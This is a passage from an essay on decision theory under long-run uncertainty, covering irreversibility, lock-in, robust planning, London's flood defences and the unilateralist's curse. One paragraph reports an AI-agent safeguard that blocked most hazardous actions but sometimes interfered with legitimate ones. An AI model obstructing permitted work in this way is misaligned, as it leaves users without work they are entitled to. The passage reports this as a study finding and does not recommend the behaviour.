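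Which tendency is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. The next table applies Epstein's model to an investment that is equally likely to quadruple the person's savings or to lose three quarters of them. For simplicity, first-period savings earn no interest and the person cares equally about all three periods.

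| Relative risk aversion | Share saved at first if the return stays unknown | Share saved at first if the person will learn it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The most cautious of these three people saves *less* because of the information. The differences are small, but they show that expecting to learn more isn't always a reason to keep more in reserve.

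Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found something similar for a possibly toxic substance that builds up over time, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. If scientists will soon know more, society can adjust its consumption later, which is a reason not to cut back yet. But planning to adjust later also exposes society to more future risk, which is a reason to cut back now. In their model, the second reason outweighs the first only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For the most common family of utility functions, which describe how much people value different levels of consumption, this means a relative risk aversion below 1, the same dividing line as in the table. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions restrictive but plausible.

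The effect can also disappear when reversing a choice is expensive but possible. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) replaced the ban on going back with costs that rise smoothly, and found that better information no longer reliably favours caution. They explain that an agent who expects to be well informed will make fewer mistakes, and so can accept a path on which mistakes do more harm. For example, a driver who expects to have a good map can risk taking a fast road with few exits.

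These exceptions may be less common than they seem. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. For a benevolent agent, the case for flexibility is strongest when a choice is close to all-or-nothing, such as letting a species die out. When the agent is choosing how much of something to do, it needs a further argument for flexibility.

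### Inaction can be irreversible too

Many laws and treaties call for special care with irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, sums up this attitude as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". The planner of the dam keeps options open by waiting, but with climate change, acting early may keep more options open, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries. A government that cuts emissions early is in effect paying for the option of avoiding severe warming if the danger turns out to be large.

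Sunstein also points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody can go back and get the oil five years earlier.

Simple precautionary rules can forbid every option. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, defends extra precautions against irreversible harm but warns that sometimes every choice risks such harm, and that regulation can cause it. The OECD gives climate policy as an example, since a society can't undo warming but also can't recover money spent on equipment it turns out not to need. In Bangladesh, a rule against risking any irreversible harm would have forbidden both tubewells and a ban on them until somebody had tested them for every possible poison. The ban might have prevented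 the arsenic disaster, but more children would have died from dirty pond water.

Defenders of precaution reply that the risks are seldom equal. In *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform accepts that the alternatives to a dangerous project have their own risks, but objects that critics talk as if every choice were equally risky on both sides. The objection is fair, but it makes the decision depend on the relative sizes of the risks, and calling one of them irreversible does not settle the decision by itself.

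Sunstein's 2008 essay distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures, from the loss of something unique, such as a species, that more of another good can't make up for. People often confuse the two. Someone might object to an extinction for the second reason even if nobody expected to learn anything more about the species. Sunstein doesn't think uniqueness makes something infinitely valuable, so an agent still has to decide how much to give up to protect it.

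An agent that pauses should also know what it is waiting for. The OECD stresses that delay has no quasi-option value if there is no way to learn. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that can, for example, delete records or make payments. Before a risky step, the system has to name what is missing, such as the user's approval, and then try to get it or hand the task to someone who can. In tests on 144 scenarios, this blocked about 90% of hazardous actions but sometimes interfered with legitimate ones. An AI agent can often get the missing information by asking one question, but this is rarely possible for choices about the next century.

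### Choices that change the chooser

The planner's study helps because the planner will judge the dam by the same standard before and after reading it, but some choices change the standard itself. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise and also changes what you care about. Having a child is one of her main examples. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on her work to argue that you can't learn what it will mean to become the person who lives with such a choice by predicting how it will turn out.

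Suppose, by your present values, life without children is worth 50 to you and life as a parent is worth 20. Becoming a parent would change your values so that you would rate the same two lives at 30 and 80. You will think you chose well whether or not you have a child. Your approval doesn't show which choice was right, because the values you judge by depend on the choice.

You could wait and ask people who already have children about the lost sleep and the expense, which matter by both standards, but they can't tell you how much to trust the values that parenthood gave them. If you can get the information you need only by making the choice, your situation is like the bottom row of the dam table, where delay is worth less than building at once. Quasi-option value then gives you no reason to put the choice off, although there may be other reasons.

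Paul suggests choosing partly by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This is reasonable when the decision is about your own life, but much less suitable for an agent that chooses for others, because a government can't justify remaking a society by wanting to discover what people would become.

People don't always notice that they are making such a choice. Ji describes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's contrast between "opting", in which a person confronts a major and often irreversible decision, and "drifting", in which they enter a new life through inertia or circumstance. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people can work towards values they don't yet fully understand. Someone who wants to appreciate classical music might start by going to a few concerts. Approaching a new value gradually at least leaves some chance to turn back.

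Governments often change the values of the people who will later judge them. If a regime teaches children to admire it, their admiration as adults is poor evidence that it governs well. But we can't dismiss every standard that a past choice helped to create. People today are right to approve of the abolition of slavery, even though they approve partly because they grew up in societies that had abolished it. It seems more promising to ask whether people would still approve after learning how they came to approve and hearing the best case against their view. That test works only where people are free to hear the case and to change course.

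### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state that persists for a very long time and resists correction. Human extinction is an extreme case, but a civilisation could also survive with bad values or institutions that nobody can change. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that nearly every past society did terrible things, often without recognising that they were wrong. It would have been bad if an ancient civilisation had preserved its values forever, and our values probably contain serious mistakes too.

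In the past, even the harshest regimes eventually changed. Rulers died or were defeated by rivals, and their successors had other ideas. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill argued that advanced AI could remove some of these sources of change. For example, AI systems might enforce an institution's rules indefinitely, without the drift that comes with each new generation of officials. If so, choices made this century could have effects that last far longer than earlier reforms did. The argument is plausible, but it is about technology that doesn't exist yet, and no institution has lasted long enough to test it.

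An institution that protects good aims from later change can also protect false beliefs about how to achieve them. Even an agent with sound values therefore takes a risk if it locks them in to stop later people from changing them for the worse, because its knowledge is still limited. Mao's officials, for example, wanted a larger harvest, but a permanent programme of killing sparrows would not have produced one.

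The dam example shows roughly how confident such an agent would need to be. Building at once gains 10 for certain and risks a loss of 100 that waiting would avoid. It is the better choice only if the probability of the good case is above 1 − (10 ÷ 100), or 90%. If the gain from acting early were only a hundredth of the possible loss, the agent would need to be 99% confident. Many people feel that confident in a plan for the very long run, but few can justify it.

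### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, a period he called the long reflection. MacAskill defended a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both want people to settle the most important moral questions, as far as they can, before committing civilisation to one path. In the dam example, the long reflection corresponds to the year of waiting, and moral and scientific progress corresponds to the study.

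The most obvious objection to delay is that it wastes potential value. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that every year in which humanity fails to settle the stars wastes an enormous amount of it, but that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, ten million years is only 1% of that time. By this reckoning, a few centuries of reflection would lose almost none of the total value.

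People alive today might reasonably object to delaying choices for the sake of reflection. About 60 million people die each year. If reflection delayed a medical technology that would have prevented half of those deaths, a century of delay would lead to three billion preventable deaths. Supporters can answer that medical research could continue, because reflection requires people to postpone only choices that would permanently determine the distant future. That answer works as long as people can identify those choices in advance, which may be hard because a treatment that greatly extends life could also keep a dictator in power for centuries.

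Someone would also have to enforce the delay. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible changes everywhere would take something like a powerful world government. If each of a hundred groups has an independent 1% chance of breaking the agreement in a century, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In the dam example, a 63% risk of losing the opportunity would be enough to favour building now. But if every group reasons this way, each will hurry to lock in its own values before the others do, which is the outcome the long reflection is supposed to prevent. An authority strong enough to stop them could itself become permanent.

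MacAskill recognises a version of this difficulty and calls it the lock-in paradox. A society that wants to keep its future open may have to make a few things very hard to change, such as free speech and safeguards against dictatorship. This seems right, but it means the people who set up the reflection have to get those few things right before they can learn from it.

Keeping options open is worth little if later people use them badly. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that world leaders would follow good moral advice even if AI systems gave it to them, since most people who decide they should give up meat or donate more to charity don't do it. The proof that learning can't reduce the value of waiting assumes that whoever decides later shares the planner's aims and understands the evidence. Suppose instead that the planner's successors might build the dam only if it will do harm. Waiting is worth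 −40 if they follow this rule and 60 if they don't, so a 30% chance that they follow it makes building now as good as waiting.

Both the people deciding now and their successors may be foolish, but the people deciding now know less. They should therefore act early to pre-empt their successors only if they have a particular reason to expect them to choose worse. A country that has just overthrown a dictator may have such a reason, because a later majority might be willing to give up elections and independent courts. While the memory of the dictatorship is fresh, the country can write both into a constitution that is hard to amend.

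## Can a plan be made to work across many possible futures?

People drafting a constitution can't wait to see which threats their country will face, and a city on a tidal river can't wait until 2100 to find out how high its flood walls should be. An agent that must act before it can learn may still find a robust option, which does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may be best in none. The agent has to think of those futures without having to predict which one will happen.

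### Robust decision making

Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in their 2003 book. Analysts begin by listing four things: the actions they could take now, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures by which they will judge success, and the models that might connect all of these. They then work in a loop:

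1. They use a computer to simulate hundreds to millions of futures, each with its own assumptions about how the world works.
2. They score every plan in every future, often by its regret, which is the gap between what the plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future.
3. They look for what the futures in which a promising plan fails have in common.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those failures, then search for futures that defeat the new version.

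Lempert and colleagues leave much of the searching to the computer because people are good at inventing plans but often overlook facts that don't suit them.

David Robalino and Robert Lempert used the method in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon. Their model contained many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and so one another's later choices. They knew some of the inputs well, but others only as ranges. They couldn't simulate every combination, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative ones, and then varied the five inputs that mattered most. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the analysis.

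They found that a tax with a subsidy can beat a tax alone if energy users want different things and the technology improves with scale or people learn about it by using it. They also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination was preferable when severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Two ministers who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree that both are at least moderately likely, in which case they can stop arguing about the numbers.

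The 2003 book applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies it tested was robust. Lempert and colleagues then tried policies that aimed at a milestone, looked for the future in which one of these did worst, and added a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the valve as a way to make sure emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive. The revised policy also had a worst case, so the researchers examined the remaining risks.

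### Minimax regret

The table shows the value of two plans, and of doing nothing, in each of three futures. The expected values are based on a 5% chance of the third future and equal chances of the other two.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 90 | −200 | 80.25 | 220 |
| Plan B | 60 | 60 | 20 | 58 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

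Plan A has the highest expected value but is disastrous in the third future. Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the third future, A loses 200 and B gains 20, so A's regret is 220. B's largest regret is 40, in the first future, so the rule picks B.

If the 5% is right, choosing B gives up 22.25 in expected value, and an agent that faced many independent choices like this one would do better by taking A each time. But A has the higher expected value only if the chance of the third future is below about 14%. The agent could choose without an exact probability if it had good reason to think the chance was well below or well above 14%, but under deep uncertainty it may not have such a reason.

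Now suppose there is a fourth future that nobody listed, in which A yields −100, B yields −300 and doing nothing yields 0. The largest regrets become 220 for A, 300 for B and 100 for doing nothing, so the minimax regret choice switches to doing nothing. B was robust across the three listed futures, but by this rule it is now the worst of the three options.

Analysts can lengthen the list by asking people who disagree to suggest futures and by having the computer combine assumptions in unfamiliar ways. This reduces unawareness, DiGiovanni's main reason for suspending judgement, but a computer can vary only what somebody has put into the model. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that a plan that copes with known futures is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they aren't sure they accept it. The idea seems plausible when known and unknown dangers cause damage in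 the same way. An extra metre of flood wall helps protect a city whatever makes the water rise, but not against an unexpected poison in its drinking water.

### Info-gap theory and adaptive pathways

Robust decision making covers a wide range of futures from the start. Analysts who use Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory instead start from a single best estimate and work out how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls this aim "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

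Suppose a town's best estimate is that the sea will rise by 50 centimetres. A light flood barrier is worth 100 if the estimate is right, and 4 less for each extra centimetre of rise. A heavy barrier costs more to build, so it is worth only 60 if the estimate is right, but it loses just 1 for each extra centimetre. If the town needs a value of at least 20, the light barrier tolerates an error of 20 centimetres and the heavy one an error of 40, so the heavy one is more robust. If the town needs at least 80, the light barrier tolerates an error of 5 centimetres, while the heavy one isn't good enough even if the estimate is right. The light barrier becomes the more robust choice when the required value is above about 47.

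This method requires no probabilities, but it relies on a best estimate. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that it tests a plan mainly near that estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. The objection is strong for choices about the next few centuries, where the best estimate may deserve little trust.

Planners using adaptive pathways decide in advance which quantities to monitor, known as signposts, and at what values they will change the plan. The town could build a light barrier on foundations strong enough for a heavy one, measure the sea level every year, and enlarge the barrier if the water rises too far. The stronger foundations cost more, but they provide quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to act on what the town learns later.

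The switch point has to allow for construction time. Suppose the light barrier is adequate up to a rise of 70 centimetres and enlarging it takes 15 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town must start building at 55 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, the town must start at 40. In either case, planners who wait for clear evidence that the barrier is inadequate will start too late.

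### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used an adaptive plan since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, works with smaller barriers and more than 300 kilometres of walls and embankments to keep out tidal floods. In *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, says the plan benefits 1.42 million people. Every five years the agency reviews signposts such as the rate of sea level rise, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk, and every ten years it updates the plan.

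One important threshold is how often the barrier closes. Staff need time between closures to maintain the gates, so the agency aims for an average of no more than about 50 closures a year. As the sea rises, it will have to close the gates for a growing number of ordinary high tides. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that higher walls upstream would let the gates stay open on some of those tides. Raising the walls therefore delays the point at which the barrier reaches its limit.

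Eventually the Environment Agency will have to upgrade the barrier at Woolwich, build a new one further downstream at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, or create areas to store floodwater. The first full update, in 2023, changed the plan considerably, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
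| Deadline for choosing the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Preferred choices | Upgrade at Woolwich, or new barrier at Long Reach | All options open |
| Time needed to plan upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Expected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 | 1,200 hectares | 598 hectares |

The agency reopened the choice of barrier because a new economic review found that the options were much closer in costs and benefits than the agency had thought. If it had committed to one in 2012, it might now be building a barrier it no longer clearly preferred. This is how an adaptive plan should work, but nobody will know for decades whether this one protects London from flooding.

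The plan may also have less time than expected. The 2023 update assumes the chosen scheme will be working by 2070, 30 years after the decision. In August 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to the report, it had closed more than 220 times, including 50 in 2013–14, and this heavy use had sped up wear and hindered repairs. If the officials are right and the agency decides in 2040, it will have only 10 to 20 years to design and build a replacement.

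For a timely warning to help, other people also have to act on it. The Environment Agency owns 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so landowners and other organisations have to raise many of the walls.

### When measures of robustness disagree

Planners have to decide what counts as robust, and their decision can change which option they should prefer. In the three-future table, B is better if they compare only worst results, and A is better if they compare only best results. B yields at least 10 in all three futures, while A does so in two. If planners raise the standard to 80, A meets it in two futures and B in none.

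In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested ten measures of robustness on real and invented water systems. They compared 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply across 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy across 28 futures, and 11 plans for an imaginary Dutch river across 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures agreed on which plan was more robust. The table gives some of the agreement rates.

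| Measures compared | Adelaide: water supply | Lake Como: irrigation | Dutch river: flood damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret and average result | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Largest regret and worst result | 46% | 90% | 98% |
| Best result and worst result | 49% | 68% | 95% |
| Largest regret and downside deviation | 63% | 6% | 87% |

In Adelaide, many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so their worst results didn't distinguish them. Downside deviation measures how far a plan's poorer results fall below its own median. For irrigation from Lake Como, ranking the plans by downside deviation gave almost the opposite order to ranking them by largest regret. Such a measure can rank a consistently bad plan highly, because the plan's poor results are no worse than its usual ones.

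The measures sometimes agree. Most of them largely did for flood damage on the Dutch river, and McPhail and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which three approaches to a decision gave similar results. They advise planners to choose a measure that suits the problem. For example, a city that must not run out of water needs a minimum standard, and the worse a failure would be, the more weight planners should give to extreme futures. This sensible advice makes the choice of measure partly a judgement about how much risk to accept, so two benevolent planners could run the same simulations and recommend different plans.

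### The case for robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad defend a version of robust satisficing for agents whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions (a credal set). Such an agent chooses the option whose expected value is good enough under the largest share of those functions.

The main argument is that the alternatives give too much influence to a few of those functions. The plan that ranks first on the agent's best guess might be catastrophic on other functions the evidence doesn't rule out. Maximality can permit a plan that is worse than an alternative on nearly all the functions, and the maxmin rule ranks plans only by their worst cases.

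This explains why a plan should have broad support, but an agent could also get broad support by choosing the plan that is *best* on the largest share of functions. Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to argue for "good enough" instead. Suppose the credal set is a committee in which 60% of members prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each member votes for one policy, the combination wins. But if the combination is replaced by two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters might split evenly between them. The tax alone would then win with 40%, although the committee's beliefs about the climate and the economy haven't changed.

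Approval voting avoids this because members can vote for every policy they consider acceptable. Most members who accept one version of the combination will also accept the other. This matters for long-run planning because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

However, the standard for "acceptable" has to stay fixed, and much work on robust decision making uses regret, which depends on what other plans are available. Suppose the original three-future table also contains a reckless plan C that pays 400, 0 and −500. Its largest regret is 520, so minimax regret rejects it. But C's payoff in the first future raises B's largest regret to 340 and A's to only 300. Adding C therefore switches the rule's choice from B to A, even though the rule would never choose C. With a fixed standard of 10, B still passes in more futures than any other plan.

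Mogensen and Thorstad give another reason for a fixed standard. If climate change made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, there would be no regret, because no available choice would have done better, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

Anyone who uses a fixed standard has to justify the number, and the table shows that moving it from 10 to 80 can reverse the choice. Several plans might also meet the standard equally often even though one of them is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a first filter and then eliminating the worse ones on other grounds. They also concede that another voting method, one without a threshold, might be better still. The methods are only a few decades old, so they have no long-run track record.

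### Probabilities through the back door

People look for robust plans because they don't trust exact probabilities. But to claim that a plan is good enough in most futures, they have to count futures, and counting each one equally looks much like giving each the same probability.

Suppose planners simulate two wet futures and one dry one. A flood wall is good enough in both wet futures, and a reservoir is good enough only in the dry one, so the wall wins by two to one. If the planners divide the dry future into three kinds of drought, the reservoir wins by three to two, even though they have learned nothing new about the weather. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972, acknowledged that it was closely related to assigning equal probabilities.

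The same problem seems to arise when an agent counts probability functions. Suppose one function gives the third future in the table a 2% chance, another gives it 30%, and the agent considers each equally likely to be correct. Savage pointed out that the agent then has an exact probability after all, 16%. The agent could maximise expected value, which would favour B.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that, on Joyce's view of credal sets, the whole set of probability functions is the right response to incomplete evidence. The functions aren't rival hypotheses of which exactly one is correct, so the weight an agent gives to part of the set is not a probability. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they admit that it doesn't help planners who count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Planners who use robust decision making usually count futures.

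Minimax regret avoids this objection, since listing a future three times doesn't change any plan's largest regret, though it still depends on which futures are listed. Planners can also find out where a plan fails without counting futures. If a flood wall fails whenever the sea rises by more than a metre, they can use that fact without deciding how many simulations should include such a rise. The method seems more trustworthy for finding and repairing a plan's weaknesses than for choosing the best plan. Lempert has described it as a way to help people frame a decision.

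### Small, reversible steps

An agent that can't list the possible futures might instead make small changes, watch what happens and reverse them when something goes wrong. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" over attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He argued that reformers who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. He also argued that they tend to suppress complaints, because a great reconstruction upsets more people than they can stop to listen to. He wanted reformers to work on the worst existing evils, which people can recognise more easily than they can agree on an ideal society.

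The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related case in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Officials usually compare a few policies that differ slightly from current ones, rather than comparing every possible policy against every value. Lindblom thought this was often wise, because past experience is a better guide to small changes than to large ones and officials can correct a small mistake fairly quickly. Trying Mao's sparrow campaign in one province first would have followed this advice.

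Small steps work badly when feedback is slow. If a government extends a programme to one new district each year and its harm takes twelve years to appear, twelve more districts will have joined before anyone sees the damage in the first. Bangladesh's tubewells spread this way, one family at a time.

Thresholds are dangerous even when feedback is quick. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years with little visible change, and then turn murky as algae take over. Suppose this happens when the runoff reaches 100 units a year, and the water won't clear again until the runoff falls below 40. If farmers increase the runoff by 5 units each year, every increase looks harmless until the one that turns the lake murky, and undoing that increase won't clear it. An agent can protect the lake only if it suspects a threshold and stops well short of it.

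Many people's small decisions can also add up to a result that few of them want. The economist Alfred Kahn described in 1966 how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers drove or flew in good weather and took the train in bad weather. Each trip by car or plane made sense, but together these choices left the railway with too few passengers to continue, and nobody had ever asked the travellers what keeping the service was worth to them.

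Finally, some goals need one large commitment. A half-built flood barrier, for example, protects nobody. Paul Schulman argued in 1975 that crewed space exploration was such a goal, because it could achieve little without a huge minimum of money and organisation. Smallpox eradication was similar in one respect, because stopping after eliminating most cases would have meant either vaccinating people indefinitely or risking the disease's return.

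The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through suits only societies whose policies are already fairly satisfactory and whose problems change slowly. This is too restrictive, because small trials can also help a society whose policies are failing. But an agent needs to know whether it can tackle its problem in small steps. Planners of the Thames defences can raise the river walls one stretch at a time, but they will have to commit to a whole new barrier at once.

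## Does the agent choose better alone or under the correction of others?

A plan that copes with many futures can still contain a mistake its author can't see. Other people may see it, which is a reason to let them share in the decision or overrule it. But involving more people doesn't help if any one of them can act without the others' agreement. The more well-meaning people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do something harmful.

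### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but it took only one person to do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several agents can act alone, so the agent most optimistic about the action decides whether it happens.

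Suppose an act is harmful and each agent independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If each can act alone, the chance that at least one of five agents goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty agents it is 88%. If the five took a majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The cause is the same as in the optimizer's curse, except that the highest estimate is now the highest among several agents instead of among several options.

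The unilateralist's curse is worst when errors are large compared with the harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five agents will go ahead. If the true value is −3, the chance is less than 1%. Estimates of long-run effects are so noisy that even very harmful acts may resemble the first case.

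The opposite problem arises when any one agent can block an act. If five agents each have a veto, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a good act as harmful, they will block it 41% of the time. Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces a bias toward acting with a bias toward inaction. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has such a veto.

### Ways to lift the curse

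Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent in this position should become less willing to act or veto alone, by enough to remove the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often helps, but it takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and they can still disagree when they have the same facts. They may also disagree about whether to share information at all, as when scientists debate publishing a method for making a virus more dangerous.

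An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, so it should ask what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. Suppose that the true values of possible acts average zero and vary about as much as the errors in agents' estimates. A lone agent should then act whenever its estimate is above 0. If two agents can act, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. Few people could work out such thresholds in real cases, but they can still require a higher estimate when more agents are able to act.

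The third approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or even let its tallest member decide, since someone chosen for an irrelevant reason is no more likely than the others to be the most optimistic. In their simulations with five agents, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. In 1974 American biologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California.

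It isn't obvious who should vote. If only those able to carry out a project take part, the vote leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. It may also leave out millions of people whom the project would affect.

Restraint can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be more memorable than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse would have done some good by making action more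 likely. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more strongly.

A majority vote blocks fewer good acts when the voters' mistakes are independent. If each of five agents independently has a 90% chance of recognising a good act, a majority will approve it 99% of the time. The vote then prevents nearly all the harm while losing almost none of the good. Ellsberg's colleagues were not independent, because they worked for the same government and had all accepted its rules on secrecy. An agent has a stronger case for acting alone if it can identify a bias that the others share. The case is weaker if nobody could reverse the act, as with publishing a secret.

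### Dispersed knowledge and the jury theorem

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason not to leave decisions to one well-meaning agent. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a reply to defenders of central planning such as Oskar Lange, he argued that the knowledge a planner would need doesn't exist in any one place. A shipper knows which boat is sailing half empty this week, and a farmer knows which field floods. Much of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone could report it.

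Prices let people use dispersed knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they know that a mine has closed. This argument against central planning applies to a perfectly benevolent planner as much as to a corrupt one, because the obstacle is the planner's limited knowledge. But prices reflect only what buyers and sellers know and care about, so they reflect the interests of people who will live in 2300 only to the extent that buyers and sellers today consider them.

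The French philosopher Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is better. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong, the majority is even more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows.

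| Number of voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

It is hard to show which column applies to distant effects. Voters may be right more than half the time about the next five years but do no better than chance about the next five hundred, in which case adding voters does not make the majority more accurate.

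### Shared blind spots

Independence is even more demanding, since people who read the same newspapers and consult the same experts tend to make the same mistakes. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension, and they criticise the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

For example, suppose that all the voters rely on the same evidence, which is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each voter is right with probability 70% if the evidence is sound and 20% if it is misleading, which makes 60% overall. The voters' errors are not independent, because misleading evidence affects everyone at once. If we consider the two cases separately, the errors are independent within each case, but the voters are no longer competent when the evidence is misleading. A very large group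 will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy can't rise above 80%, however many people vote.

If the five agents in the earlier example share a blind spot completely, so that either all of them misjudge the harmful act or none do, the act occurs 10% of the time whether they vote or act alone. This removes both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of voting.

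Markets also can't reveal a danger that none of their participants know about. Pooling everything that buyers, drillers and officials knew would not have revealed the arsenic in Bangladesh's first tubewells, and the strong demand for wells would only have made everyone more confident in them.

An agent can therefore gain more from advisers who make different mistakes than from advisers who are individually more accurate. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time but always agree, so their majority is also right 80% of the time. If the agent replaces two of them with independent advisers who are each right only 70% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time.

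### Rulers without checks

Some people think a wise and well-meaning ruler does better without opponents to slow things down. They often cite Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore while it became rich. Economists can't run an experiment on this, but they have studied whether countries grow faster under particular leaders.

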